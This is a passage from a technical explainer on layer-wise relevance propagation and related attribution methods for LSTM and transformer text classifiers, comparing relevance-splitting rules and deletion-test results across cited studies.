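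Changing the rule for splitting relevance can have a much larger effect than changing ε. Bach and colleagues also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. In the toy classifier, h1 then gets the whole score of 2 and passes all of it to "thrilling", so "dull" gets zero. The total is still 2, but the heatmap no longer shows evidence against the class. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that this setting was more stable than another on GoogleNet, a deep image network. In a mixed review, it would hide the words that count against the class, which the reader most needs to see.

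The gamma rule gives positive weights extra influence. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), it gives the same result as gradient times input when gamma is zero. Larger gamma values give more robust explanations that are closer to Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs.

The activation function also affects LRP scores. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input, except that it replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. The slope and ratio are equal for ReLU but can differ widely for tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. At an input of 2, tanh has a slope of only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.96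 / 2 = 0.48. This ratio is the average slope between 0 and 2, so LRP is less prone to the saturation problem at such a unit, much like integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

The ratio of output to input is a bad substitute for the slope of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is 0.5 at an input of 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid activations, and they suspect these extreme ratios were the reason.

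The newsgroup network contains only ReLU and max-pooling, so its LRP scores differ from gradient times input only because of ε and the constants that LRP shares out. Much of LRP's advantage over sensitivity analysis on that network probably comes from keeping the sign and multiplying by the input, which gradient times input also does. In other networks, LRP is a separate method from gradient times input. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* criticises papers that treat the two as equivalent in general, because LSTMs contain tanh functions and products. For transformers, LRP needs further rules to handle the attention and normalisation layers.

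### Gates in recurrent networks

An LSTM keeps a memory that it updates at each word:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new signal

output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

The gates are sigmoid units, while the signal comes from a tanh unit and can be negative. LRP can handle the addition with the epsilon rule, but a product doesn't divide naturally into contributions from its two factors. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8 to give 0.4, setting either to zero removes the whole 0.4.

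*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* compares four ways to split the relevance of a product. The table shows what each would do with a relevance of 1 if the gate is 0.9 and the signal is −0.6:

| Rule | Gate's share | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | none | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional | gate / (gate + signal) | 3 | −2 |
| Absolute | size of gate / sum of both sizes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
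| Equal halves | one half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, since the shares always add up to 1. The proportional rule looks like the rule for ordinary layers, but it adds the gate to the signal, whereas the LSTM multiplies them. When the two nearly cancel, the shares become very large. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues later had to raise ε to 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable on a sentiment classifier, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules (*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, 2019).

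Arras, Montavon and colleagues introduced the signal-takes-all rule in 2017. It gives gates no relevance, which they justified by reasoning that a gate controls how much information passes but isn't itself the information. The gate's value still affects the result, because a nearly closed gate makes the product of gate and signal small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gives gates no relevance, citing signs that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates receive some.

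This rule also determines how relevance travels back through a text. The final memory is a sum with one term per word, which is the word's signal multiplied by its input gate and every later forget gate. LRP divides the memory's relevance in proportion to these terms. At least in this simplified account, where signals don't depend on earlier outputs, early words lose relevance only because the forget gates shrink their terms. Gradients shrink with the forget gates too, but also with the output gates and the slope of tanh.

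Arras, Montavon and colleagues found that, on film-review sentences of at least 19 words, LRP spread relevance slightly more evenly than sensitivity analysis, which gave very little to the opening words. They attribute this partly to vanishing gradients. The second half of the sentences still received most of the relevance under both methods, which they suggest is because reviewers often give their verdict at the end.

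### The addition and subtraction test

Nobody knows the correct relevance of each word in a real sentence, so *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* uses the arithmetic task on which gradient times input did well. Each test sequence had 13 or 14 numbers, and the network had to add or subtract two of them, which were placed in a separate input slot. All 50 LSTMs for each task had a single memory cell and a mean squared error below 0.0001. The networks had learned the arithmetic, so a bad explanation couldn't be due to a poorly trained model.

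For subtraction, relevance should rise with the first number and fall with the second, so the ideal correlations are 100% and −100%. All relevance should also go to those two numbers. The averages were:

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal halves | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
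| LRP, absolute | 1.2% | −23.0% | 15.1% |
| LRP, proportional | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

The proportional and absolute rules were no better at locating the numbers that mattered than spreading relevance evenly, which would put about 15% on any two of 13 or 14 numbers. Both rules conserve relevance at each product, as the successful rule does, which supports Bach and colleagues' warning that conservation isn't enough.

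Some methods did better on addition. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero and measures the change in output, had correlations of almost 100% with both numbers. So did contextual decomposition, which tracks the contribution of a chosen word or phrase through an LSTM. The proportional rule still failed, with correlations of 0.8% and 10.1%. According to the paper, the methods differed between the two tasks because a network can add two numbers without storing their order, but needs the order to subtract them and uses its gates to store it. Occlusion may also have made the networks' outputs unreliable, because their training included no sequences with one of the two numbers missing.

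Failing this test is good evidence against a method. If a rule can't explain a network with one memory cell and 17 adjustable parameters, there is little reason to trust it on a sentiment classifier with far more of both. Passing is weaker evidence in a method's favor, because language is rarely as simple as this linear task. The signal-takes-all rule also did worse when Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the LSTMs more memory cells. They suspect that the larger networks stored some of the numbers' values in their gates, where this rule assigns no relevance.

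In a second experiment by Arras and colleagues, the signal-takes-all rule missed an input that the outcome depended on. An agent in a simple game collected coins, which counted only after it had picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward, using the moneybag to open the input gate of a coin counter. The signal-takes-all rule gave the moneybag no relevance, while the proportional and equal-halves rules, which had failed at arithmetic, both gave it some. This network had no forget or output gates, and Arras and colleagues illustrate the result with individual game sequences, so it doesn't overturn the arithmetic results. But it shows that the best rule depends on how a particular network uses its gates.

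In a sentiment classifier, a word like "not" could act through an LSTM's gates, changing how the network treats the words after it. The signal-takes-all rule would miss this effect because it gives gates no relevance. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* offers some reassurance. It applied the rule to 213 two-word phrases that an LSTM had classified as negative, each a negation followed by a positive word. With the negative class as the target, the negation had an average relevance of +2.5 and the positive word −1.4. At least part of the negation's effect must therefore have passed through the signals, but the scores don't show how much passed through the gates.

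### Deep Taylor decomposition

Some of LRP's developers later gave its rules a theoretical justification called deep Taylor decomposition. It uses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its slopes at that point. If the function is zero there (a root point), its value at the actual input is roughly a sum with one term for each input variable. Each term is the slope for that variable times the variable's distance from its value at the root, and it can serve as the variable's relevance.

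Bach and colleagues had considered applying Taylor decomposition to a whole network at once. They noted that the nearest root point may be an input that looks the same as the original, which makes the explanation uninformative. Deep Taylor decomposition instead treats the relevance of one neuron at a time as a function of the layer below. Different root points give different LRP rules, including the α = 1, β = 0 form of the alpha-beta rule.

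Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the same argument for gates. They model the relevance of a product as:

sigmoid(gate input) × tanh(signal input) × constant

The sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal input is zero. The nearest root therefore differs from the actual values only in the signal input, so the signal gets all the relevance. The other three rules have no such derivation, and this rule matches its derivation only approximately. If the signal input is 2, the expansion uses 2 where the network uses tanh(2), or about 0.96. The two agree exactly only if the LSTM's tanh is replaced by a ReLU or removed.

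*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) raises more fundamental objections to the theory. It proves that the root points must lie in the same linear region as the input, where the same ReLUs are active. If small changes in a layer's input leave its root point fixed, the result takes a form similar to gradient times input. If the root point varies with the input, the theory can justify any explanation. The paper concludes that the theory "violates its own assumptions". A deep Taylor derivation is therefore a weak reason to prefer one LRP rule over another, though this doesn't show that the rules give bad explanations.

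*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) also calls the theory an inappropriate foundation. It reports that LRP heatmaps for image networks hardly depend on the target class, and suggests that they mostly reflect which ReLUs were active and which positions max-pooling selected. This problem seems less serious for signed scores on text, since the same post produced different heatmaps for "space" and "medicine" in the newsgroup network.

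## Layer-wise relevance propagation in transformers

A transformer multiplies computed quantities together in every layer, which causes the same difficulty for LRP as the gates of an LSTM do. It also divides by quantities computed from the text, which causes a separate problem.

### Attention and layer normalisation

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in every layer. For attention, it computes three new lists from each token's numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every token's key, which gives one attention score per token. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the values:

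- scoreᵢ = query · keyᵢ / √d, where d is the length of a key
- weights = softmax(scores)
- output = sum of weightᵢ × valueᵢ

Layer normalisation keeps a token's numbers in a steady range. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant c to prevent division by zero:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + c)

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) worked out how attention and layer normalisation affect relevance under gradient times input, which matches basic LRP in simple ReLU networks. Layer normalisation removes nearly all of the relevance. Scaling all its inputs together leaves its outputs almost unchanged. For example, it turns 3 and 1 into 1 and −1, and does the same to 6 and 2. The gradient-times-input scores add up to the rate at which the output changes under this scaling, so their total is almost zero. The share of relevance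 that remains is 1 − variance / (variance + c), where c is the small constant that layer normalisation adds to the variance. If the variance is 1 and c is 10⁻⁶, that share is about one millionth.

In attention, a token affects the output through its value and through the attention weights, which depend on its query and key. The total relevance therefore changes by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors. This covariance is rarely zero, since the transformer computes the scores from the same vectors. As a result, the explanation exaggerates some attention operations and understates others.

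### Treating the weights as constants

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by holding part of the calculation fixed. They treat the attention weights as constants, so attention becomes an ordinary weighted sum and the proportional rule applies:

share for token i = (valueᵢ × weightᵢ / sum over k of valueₖ × weightₖ) × relevance of the output

For layer normalisation, they treat the standard deviation as a constant. Only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is also linear:

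share for xᵢ = xᵢ × (δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / (sum over k of xₖ × (δₖⱼ − 1/N)) × relevance of yⱼ

N is the number of values averaged, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With the inputs 3 and 1, the first output is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If its relevance is 1, the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5.

The method is easy to program. A developer marks the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants and runs gradient times input. Later papers call it CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It resembles the signal-takes-all rule for LSTMs, which Ali and colleagues cite as a precedent, and has the same limitation. Queries and keys get no relevance, so a word that affects the result only by directing attention to other words scores zero.

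According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations also had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. AttnLRP, a later method, passes relevance through these functions unchanged, as basic LRP does with an active ReLU.

### Propagating through the weights

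Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend LRP to the calculation of the attention weights. Applying the ordinary rule to weights and values separately would give each side the full relevance and double the total, so they divide each product's relevance equally:

relevance of weightᵢ = relevance of valueᵢ = ½ × (weightᵢ × valueᵢ / output) × relevance of the output

If a value has many numbers, the weight's relevance is the sum over all of them. Relevance then passes from the weights back to the attention scores:

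relevance of scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ × (Rᵢ − weightᵢ × sum of all Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the relevance of weight i. Each score is itself a product of a query and a key, so they again get half each. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP in effect uses the same treatment as CP-LRP.

A reasonable argument for the equal split is that a product becomes zero if either factor does. But the same rule did badly when LSTMs had to subtract two numbers, although that result doesn't carry over directly to attention.

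Achtibat and colleagues designed their softmax rule not to conserve relevance exactly. Softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when every attention score is zero, so they let a hidden constant absorb part of the relevance. A rule that forces conservation can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step then divides by a number close to zero. In an example with the language model LLaMA 2-7B, two such rules produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

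### One attention step under both treatments

Suppose "thrilling" has an attention score of 2.1 and a value of 4, and "dull" has a score of 1 and a value of −4. Softmax gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2. Suppose also that the output's relevance is 2 and the query comes from "dull".

CP-LRP gives each word its term in the sum, +3 and −1. AttnLRP halves these terms, so the values get +1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights. The softmax rule then gives the scores these relevances:

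- "thrilling": 2.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) ≈ 1.6
- "dull": 1 × (−0.5 − 0.25 × 1) ≈ −0.8

Half of each goes to the word's key. The other halves go to the query, which belongs to "dull".

| | "Thrilling" | "Dull" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| AttnLRP, values | +1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| AttnLRP, keys | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| AttnLRP, query | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| AttnLRP, all | +2.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |

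The softmax rule absorbs the missing 0.2. The two methods give the same signs here, but AttnLRP assigns "dull" some positive relevance for directing attention to "thrilling", which makes its score less negative.

### Tests on text classifiers

Ali and colleagues tested CP-LRP on seven text datasets, including film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), tweets and dialogue. In their main test, they replaced every token with a placeholder for unknown words, then restored the original tokens from most to least relevant. They recorded the probability of the correct class along the way and measured the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Three of the datasets gave these results:

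| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. The attention rule alone made the result on IMDB slightly worse, and adding it to the normalisation rule barely improved the result on SST-2. It helped more in a second test on SST-2, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured how far the class scores moved. In that test, adding it to the normalisation rule cut the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

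They also used CP-LRP to look for bias in a film-review classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They used it to explain the difference between the positive and negative class scores. Male and female names had similar relevance overall, but the names that pushed most strongly towards "positive" were mainly common Western male ones, such as "lee" and "barry". Those that pushed most strongly towards "negative" included "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein".

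Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on a much larger model, LLaMA 2-7B. They added a final layer that classified IMDB reviews with 93% accuracy, and also tested the model's original task, predicting the next word, on Wikipedia articles. For 4,000 texts from each source, they replaced tokens with zeros, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output:

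| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient times input came close to the best result in the 2022 test on IMDB, but here it was barely better than chance. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients in models with many layers. Their score for integrated gradients may be too low, because they ran it with only 20 steps, the lowest number its inventors found usually sufficient.

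AttnLRP's largest advantage over CP-LRP was in question answering. With Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each token to a few specialised subnetworks, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was in the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the figures were 94% and 91%. These tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since the model may also rely on words outside the answer.

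### Disagreement with leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out scoring removes one word at a time and measures how much the class score changes. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat this method as the standard that LRP should approximate, and argue that AttnLRP departs from it for two reasons.

The rule for products splits relevance equally between two factors, so the scores depend on how the network groups a multiplication. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 might have a relevance of 24 to divide among the three numbers. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, they get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. The product is the same either way, and each number's leave-one-out score is 24, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

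You et al. confirmed this with a small image classifier whose attention had no softmax, which let them change the order of multiplication without changing the output. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with the leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these also disagreed with the leave-one-out scores, with a correlation of −0.37.

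Gradient times input and integrated gradients avoid this weakness because their scores depend only on how the class score varies with the input, not on how the network calculates it. It is unclear how much the weakness matters for ordinary text classifiers, because standard attention applies softmax between its two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping.

The other reason is the softmax rule, which describes only small changes in the attention scores. If several scores are large but similar, the weights look flat and the rule finds little to distinguish the tokens, although removing one might change the output a great deal. To test this, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which bypasses softmax, on BERT classifiers for film reviews. They hid one token at a time from the attention mechanism to obtain the leave-one-out scores. The table shows the average correlation with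 those scores, and the area between the two deletion curves:

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, but hardly better on the longer IMDB reviews. On SST, bypassing softmax helped most in the middle and later layers of BERT.

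On IMDB, leave-one-out did less than half as well as either form of LRP at ordering words for deletion, so disagreement with it isn't enough to show that AttnLRP is unfaithful. Leave-one-out probably did worse because long reviews contain repetition. If a review contains two similar complaints, removing either one changes little, so leave-one-out gives both a low score even if together they decided the result.

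In the deletion tests on IMDB, AttnLRP did better with LLaMA 2-7B and CP-LRP did slightly better with BERT, so these tests don't settle the choice between the two methods either. Someone explaining a BERT classifier could reasonably start with CP-LRP, which is simpler, and check it against AttnLRP if they suspect that some words affect the prediction mainly by changing where the model attends.

### Relevance carried by word positions

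A transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so it needs extra information about each token's position. BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding. LLaMA instead rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier forms of LRP gave no score to this positional information. Their method, PA-LRP, scores it and adds the result to the word scores.

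When positions enter at the input, the epsilon rule divides the relevance between the position and the embedding:

share for the position = position / (position + embedding + ε) × relevance

For example, if a word's embedding is 2, its position number is 0.5 and their sum has a relevance of 5, the embedding gets 4 and the position gets 1. A method that counts only the embedding leaves out the position's 1. When a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, PA-LRP gives the position half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key, in every layer. It then adds the positive parts of the embedding and position relevances.

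With LLaMA 2-7B trained on IMDB, PA-LRP scored higher than AttnLRP in the token-restoring test (0.796 compared with 0.779) and had a lower error in the class scores (6.52 compared with 7.63). On the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, it reduced that error by 39%. (The paper's text gives 51.41%, but this matches its results for a variant that used position relevance alone.) When the least relevant tokens were removed first, PA-LRP's error on Tiny-LLaMA was slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.08 compared with 4.03).

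The variant that used only position relevance did nearly as well as AttnLRP on several measures. One reason is that the rule gives a rotation a fixed share of the query's and key's relevance, and that relevance also depends on the words. A high position score therefore doesn't show that moving the word would change the prediction.

Bakish and colleagues also build a small network whose output depends only on position. Existing rules give every word a score of zero, a result the researchers call unfaithful. Zero is correct if a word's score should measure the effect of choosing that word over another, but wrong if it should measure the effect of having any word in that position.

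PA-LRP discards negative relevance in its final scores, so they no longer add up to the class score and a heatmap can't show which words count against the class.

### Rules for basic operations

Most LRP software has rules for whole components such as an attention layer, so developers must write new code when a model's design changes. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. DynamicLRP follows the graph of operations that a deep-learning library already records for computing gradients.

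The recorded graph doesn't contain every value LRP needs. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the library doesn't need to store a and b, but LRP needs them to split c's relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise, and continues back through the graph until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing one. It then completes the postponed split and passes the relevance on.

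DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 text, image and sound models. (The counts for the individual models add up to 30,865, but with either total, 25 operations lacked a rule.) This shows that the software can run on many designs, but not that its explanations are faithful. For additions, the paper proposes splitting relevance between the two inputs in proportion to their absolute sizes. Bach and colleagues' linear example showed how such a rule can make evidence against a class look like support for it.

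Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP's faithfulness on image classification and question answering, but not on text classification. In question answering, the top-scoring token was in the correct answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46. It was faster, processing 9.7 images per second compared with AttnLRP's 6.0, but used more memory, 1.6 GB compared with 0.96 GB.

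### Cost

The number of passes through the model shows why researchers want an alternative to leave-one-out. For a review of 400 tokens, the methods need:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| CP-LRP | 1 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 1, or 2 to save memory | 1 |
| DynamicLRP | 1, plus some recomputation | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 20 | 20 |
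| Leave-one-out | 401 | 0 |

CP-LRP can be faster than gradient times input because it treats some terms as constants, which shortens the backward pass. On SST-2, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation for CP-LRP, 0.017 for gradient times input, and 0.024 for the prediction.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* also needs one forward and one backward pass, and it uses AttnLRP's softmax step. It gives the query, key and value routes adjustable weights instead of fixed shares, so a user could make it behave more like AttnLRP or more like CP-LRP. But its comparison of word-scoring methods didn't include AttnLRP.

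### Uses outside text classification

LRP takes little compute, so it is also practical for tasks other than making heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find neurons that mattered when the language model Phi-1.5 completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". When they switched off a neuron associated with cold and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

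Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP while a model is answering questions about images or sound. Their method adjusts the keys and values so that the image or sound receives more relevance. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9% on questions about whether an object appears in a picture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a version of AttnLRP to forecasting models. It estimates how strongly the forecast depends on each input by averaging the size of that input's relevance over many examples.

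## Tests on topic and sentiment classification

The deletion curves for BERT and LLaMA go back to the first use of LRP on text. In 2016, Arras and colleagues wanted to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis without relying on anyone's opinion of the heatmaps. Image classification researchers were already altering pixels in order of relevance, and Arras and colleagues applied the same idea to words.

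### The word-deletion test

The test has four steps:

1. Score every word of the text for a chosen target class.
2. Delete the word with the highest relevance by setting its embedding to zero.
3. Classify the text again and record the result.
4. Delete the next word in the original ranking, and so on.

If the scores are good, the first few deletions should damage the classification much more than random deletions do. In the toy classifier, deleting a word means setting its value to zero. With the negative class at a score of 0, this gives:

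| Text | Positive class score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 2 | 0.88 |
| Without "thrilling" | −1 | 0.27 |
| Without "dull" | 6 | over 0.99 |

In this example, LRP gives "thrilling" +6 and "dull" −4, so the test removes "thrilling" first. The prediction changes to negative, which means LRP passes. Sensitivity analysis gives the same words 9 and 16, so the test removes "dull" first. Sensitivity analysis fails because the classifier's confidence in "positive" rises.

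The test checks only how the scores rank the words. LRP gives "thrilling" +6, twice the 3 points that the class score actually drops, but any score above that of "dull" would have given the same result.

### Newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues ran the test on 20 Newsgroups, the collection of posts on which they had trained their convolutional network. They used the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words, and deleted up to 50 words from each. The longer of their two papers on this network has three versions of the test:

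| Posts | Target class | Deleted first | Accuracy should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Highest relevance | Fall |
| Misclassified | True class | Lowest relevance | Rise |
| Misclassified | Class the network wrongly predicted | Highest relevance | Rise |

Arras and colleagues tried each version on three networks, whose filters covered one, two or three words. LRP changed the accuracy most in all nine cases. In the second version, sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion. The test required words that counted against the true class, but the lowest sensitivity scores were mostly zeros, which belonged to words with no influence on the network.

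This is good evidence that LRP is better than sensitivity analysis on this kind of network. The test didn't include gradient times input, which would probably have done about as well as LRP because their scores on this network are nearly the same.

Arras and colleagues also used the word scores to build a single vector for each post. They multiplied each word's embedding by the word's relevance and added up the results, so that the most relevant words dominated the sum. In a finer version, they multiplied each number in the embedding by its own relevance. They then classified half of the posts by comparing their vectors with the nearest ones in the other half. The accuracies were:

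| Weighting | Number by number | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.8076 | 0.7847 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.7993 | 0.7767 |
| Word-frequency weighting | – | 0.6816 |
| Equal weights | – | 0.6208 |

Word-frequency weighting (TF-IDF) favours words that occur in few documents. Both explanation methods beat it easily, but LRP beats sensitivity analysis by less than one percentage point, about twice the standard deviation between random splits of the posts.

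Both methods may also have done well because the vectors carried the network's own prediction along with the content of the post. Arras and colleagues explained the class that the network predicted, so when it predicted "space", the weights favoured the words that had led to that prediction. The network classified 80.19% of posts correctly, and the best vectors reached 80.76%. For the linear classifier, the figures were 80.10% and 79.78%. Arras and colleagues treat the vectors' accuracy as a measure of how explainable a classifier is, but it seems at least as likely that it measures how accurate the classifier is.

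### Film-review sentences

Sentiment is a better test of signed scores than topic, because a single sentence often contains both praise and criticism. In 2017, Arras and colleagues explained the predictions of a bidirectional LSTM from Li and colleagues that sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The model classified 46.3% of sentences correctly. For the test, the researchers deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words.

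LRP again had the largest effect on both correctly classified and misclassified sentences. Sensitivity analysis again did worse than random deletion at finding the words that counted against the true class. It showed the same weakness in its ten highest-scoring words for the class "very positive", which included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". These are strong words but not positive ones. LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", though also "wall" and "screen". LRP gave its lowest scores to words such as "wrong" and "forgettable".

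*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* repeats the test with nine methods on the same network and sentences, deleting one, two or three words. The researchers put the changes in accuracy on a scale where random deletion is 0 and the best form of occlusion is 100:

| Method | Correct sentences, highest relevance first | Misclassified sentences, lowest relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
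| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage here because it scores words by removing them, which is almost the same as the test. The researchers included it as a practical upper limit. LRP nearly reached that limit on correct sentences with far less computation. The standard deviations reported in that column are as high as 16 points, so the top four methods are practically tied.

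Scores differ much more between the LRP rules. The gate rule that did well on the arithmetic test scored 97, and the three that did badly scored between −3 and 15. A paper that reports using "LRP" on an LSTM without naming the gate rule therefore leaves out the most important detail.

On misclassified sentences, even the better LRP rule got only halfway to the limit, as did occlusion when it measured the class score. A deletion corrects a mistake only if it raises the true class above the other classes, and the score of one class gives no information about the others. A class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores, which is probably why occlusion did so much better when it measured probability. Explaining the difference between two class scores might close part of this gap.

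### Negation and combinations of words

LRP can give "not" positive or negative relevance, depending on the word that follows. With "very negative" as the target class, Arras and colleagues found that "not" and "n't" had negative relevance before words like "horrible" and "waste", and positive relevance before words like "funny", "good" and "worth". This makes sense, since "not horrible" is evidence against a very negative review and "not funny" is evidence for one.

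The 2019 comparison found similar patterns when it averaged relevance scores over many short phrases. In phrases like "very good", with the positive class as the target, the amplifier ("very") averaged +1.1 and the sentiment word ("good") +4.5. In 1,745 phrases like "not very good", with the negative class as the target, the negation averaged +2.74, the amplifier −0.34 and the sentiment word −2.00. In both cases, the amplifier's score had the same sign as the score of the word it strengthens.

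The heatmaps also suggested causes for particular mistakes. In one misclassified sentence, "never" seemed to have little effect on the network's output, perhaps because the strong response to "fails" outweighed the negation. In another, the network failed to interpret the words before "must-see". When the researchers rewrote that sentence with a plain negation, the network responded to "neither" but not to "never". Using heatmaps to form guesses and then testing those guesses on new sentences seems sensible. For such work, the researchers recommend explaining the predicted class instead of the true one.

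But one score per word leaves out how the words combine. Suppose "not funny" receives +2.5 for "not" and −1.4 for "funny", with the negative class as the target. A classifier that adds 2.5 for every "not" and subtracts 1.4 for every "funny" would produce these scores, but a classifier that has learned to reverse the sentiment of whatever follows "not" could produce them too. A reader would need another phrase, such as "not horrible", to tell the two classifiers apart.

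Contextual decomposition is meant to fill this gap by scoring whole phrases. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) split every quantity in an LSTM into a part that comes only from the chosen phrase and a part that involves anything else. At each step, they multiply out the products of gates and signals. They add products of two phrase terms to the first part, and products of a phrase term and an outside term to the second.

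This requires breaking up functions like tanh, which don't divide neatly over a sum. Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the terms could be added. For two terms, the share of the first is:

share of y₁ = ½ × [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

If y₁ is 2 and y₂ is 1, the shares are about 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to tanh(3), or just under 1.

With phrase scores, one can measure the effect of a negation directly by subtracting the scores of the individual words from the score of the whole phrase. For example, if "not funny" scores −1.5 for the positive class, "not" alone −0.5 and "funny" alone +2, the combination accounts for −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −3, a value that word scores alone do not provide.

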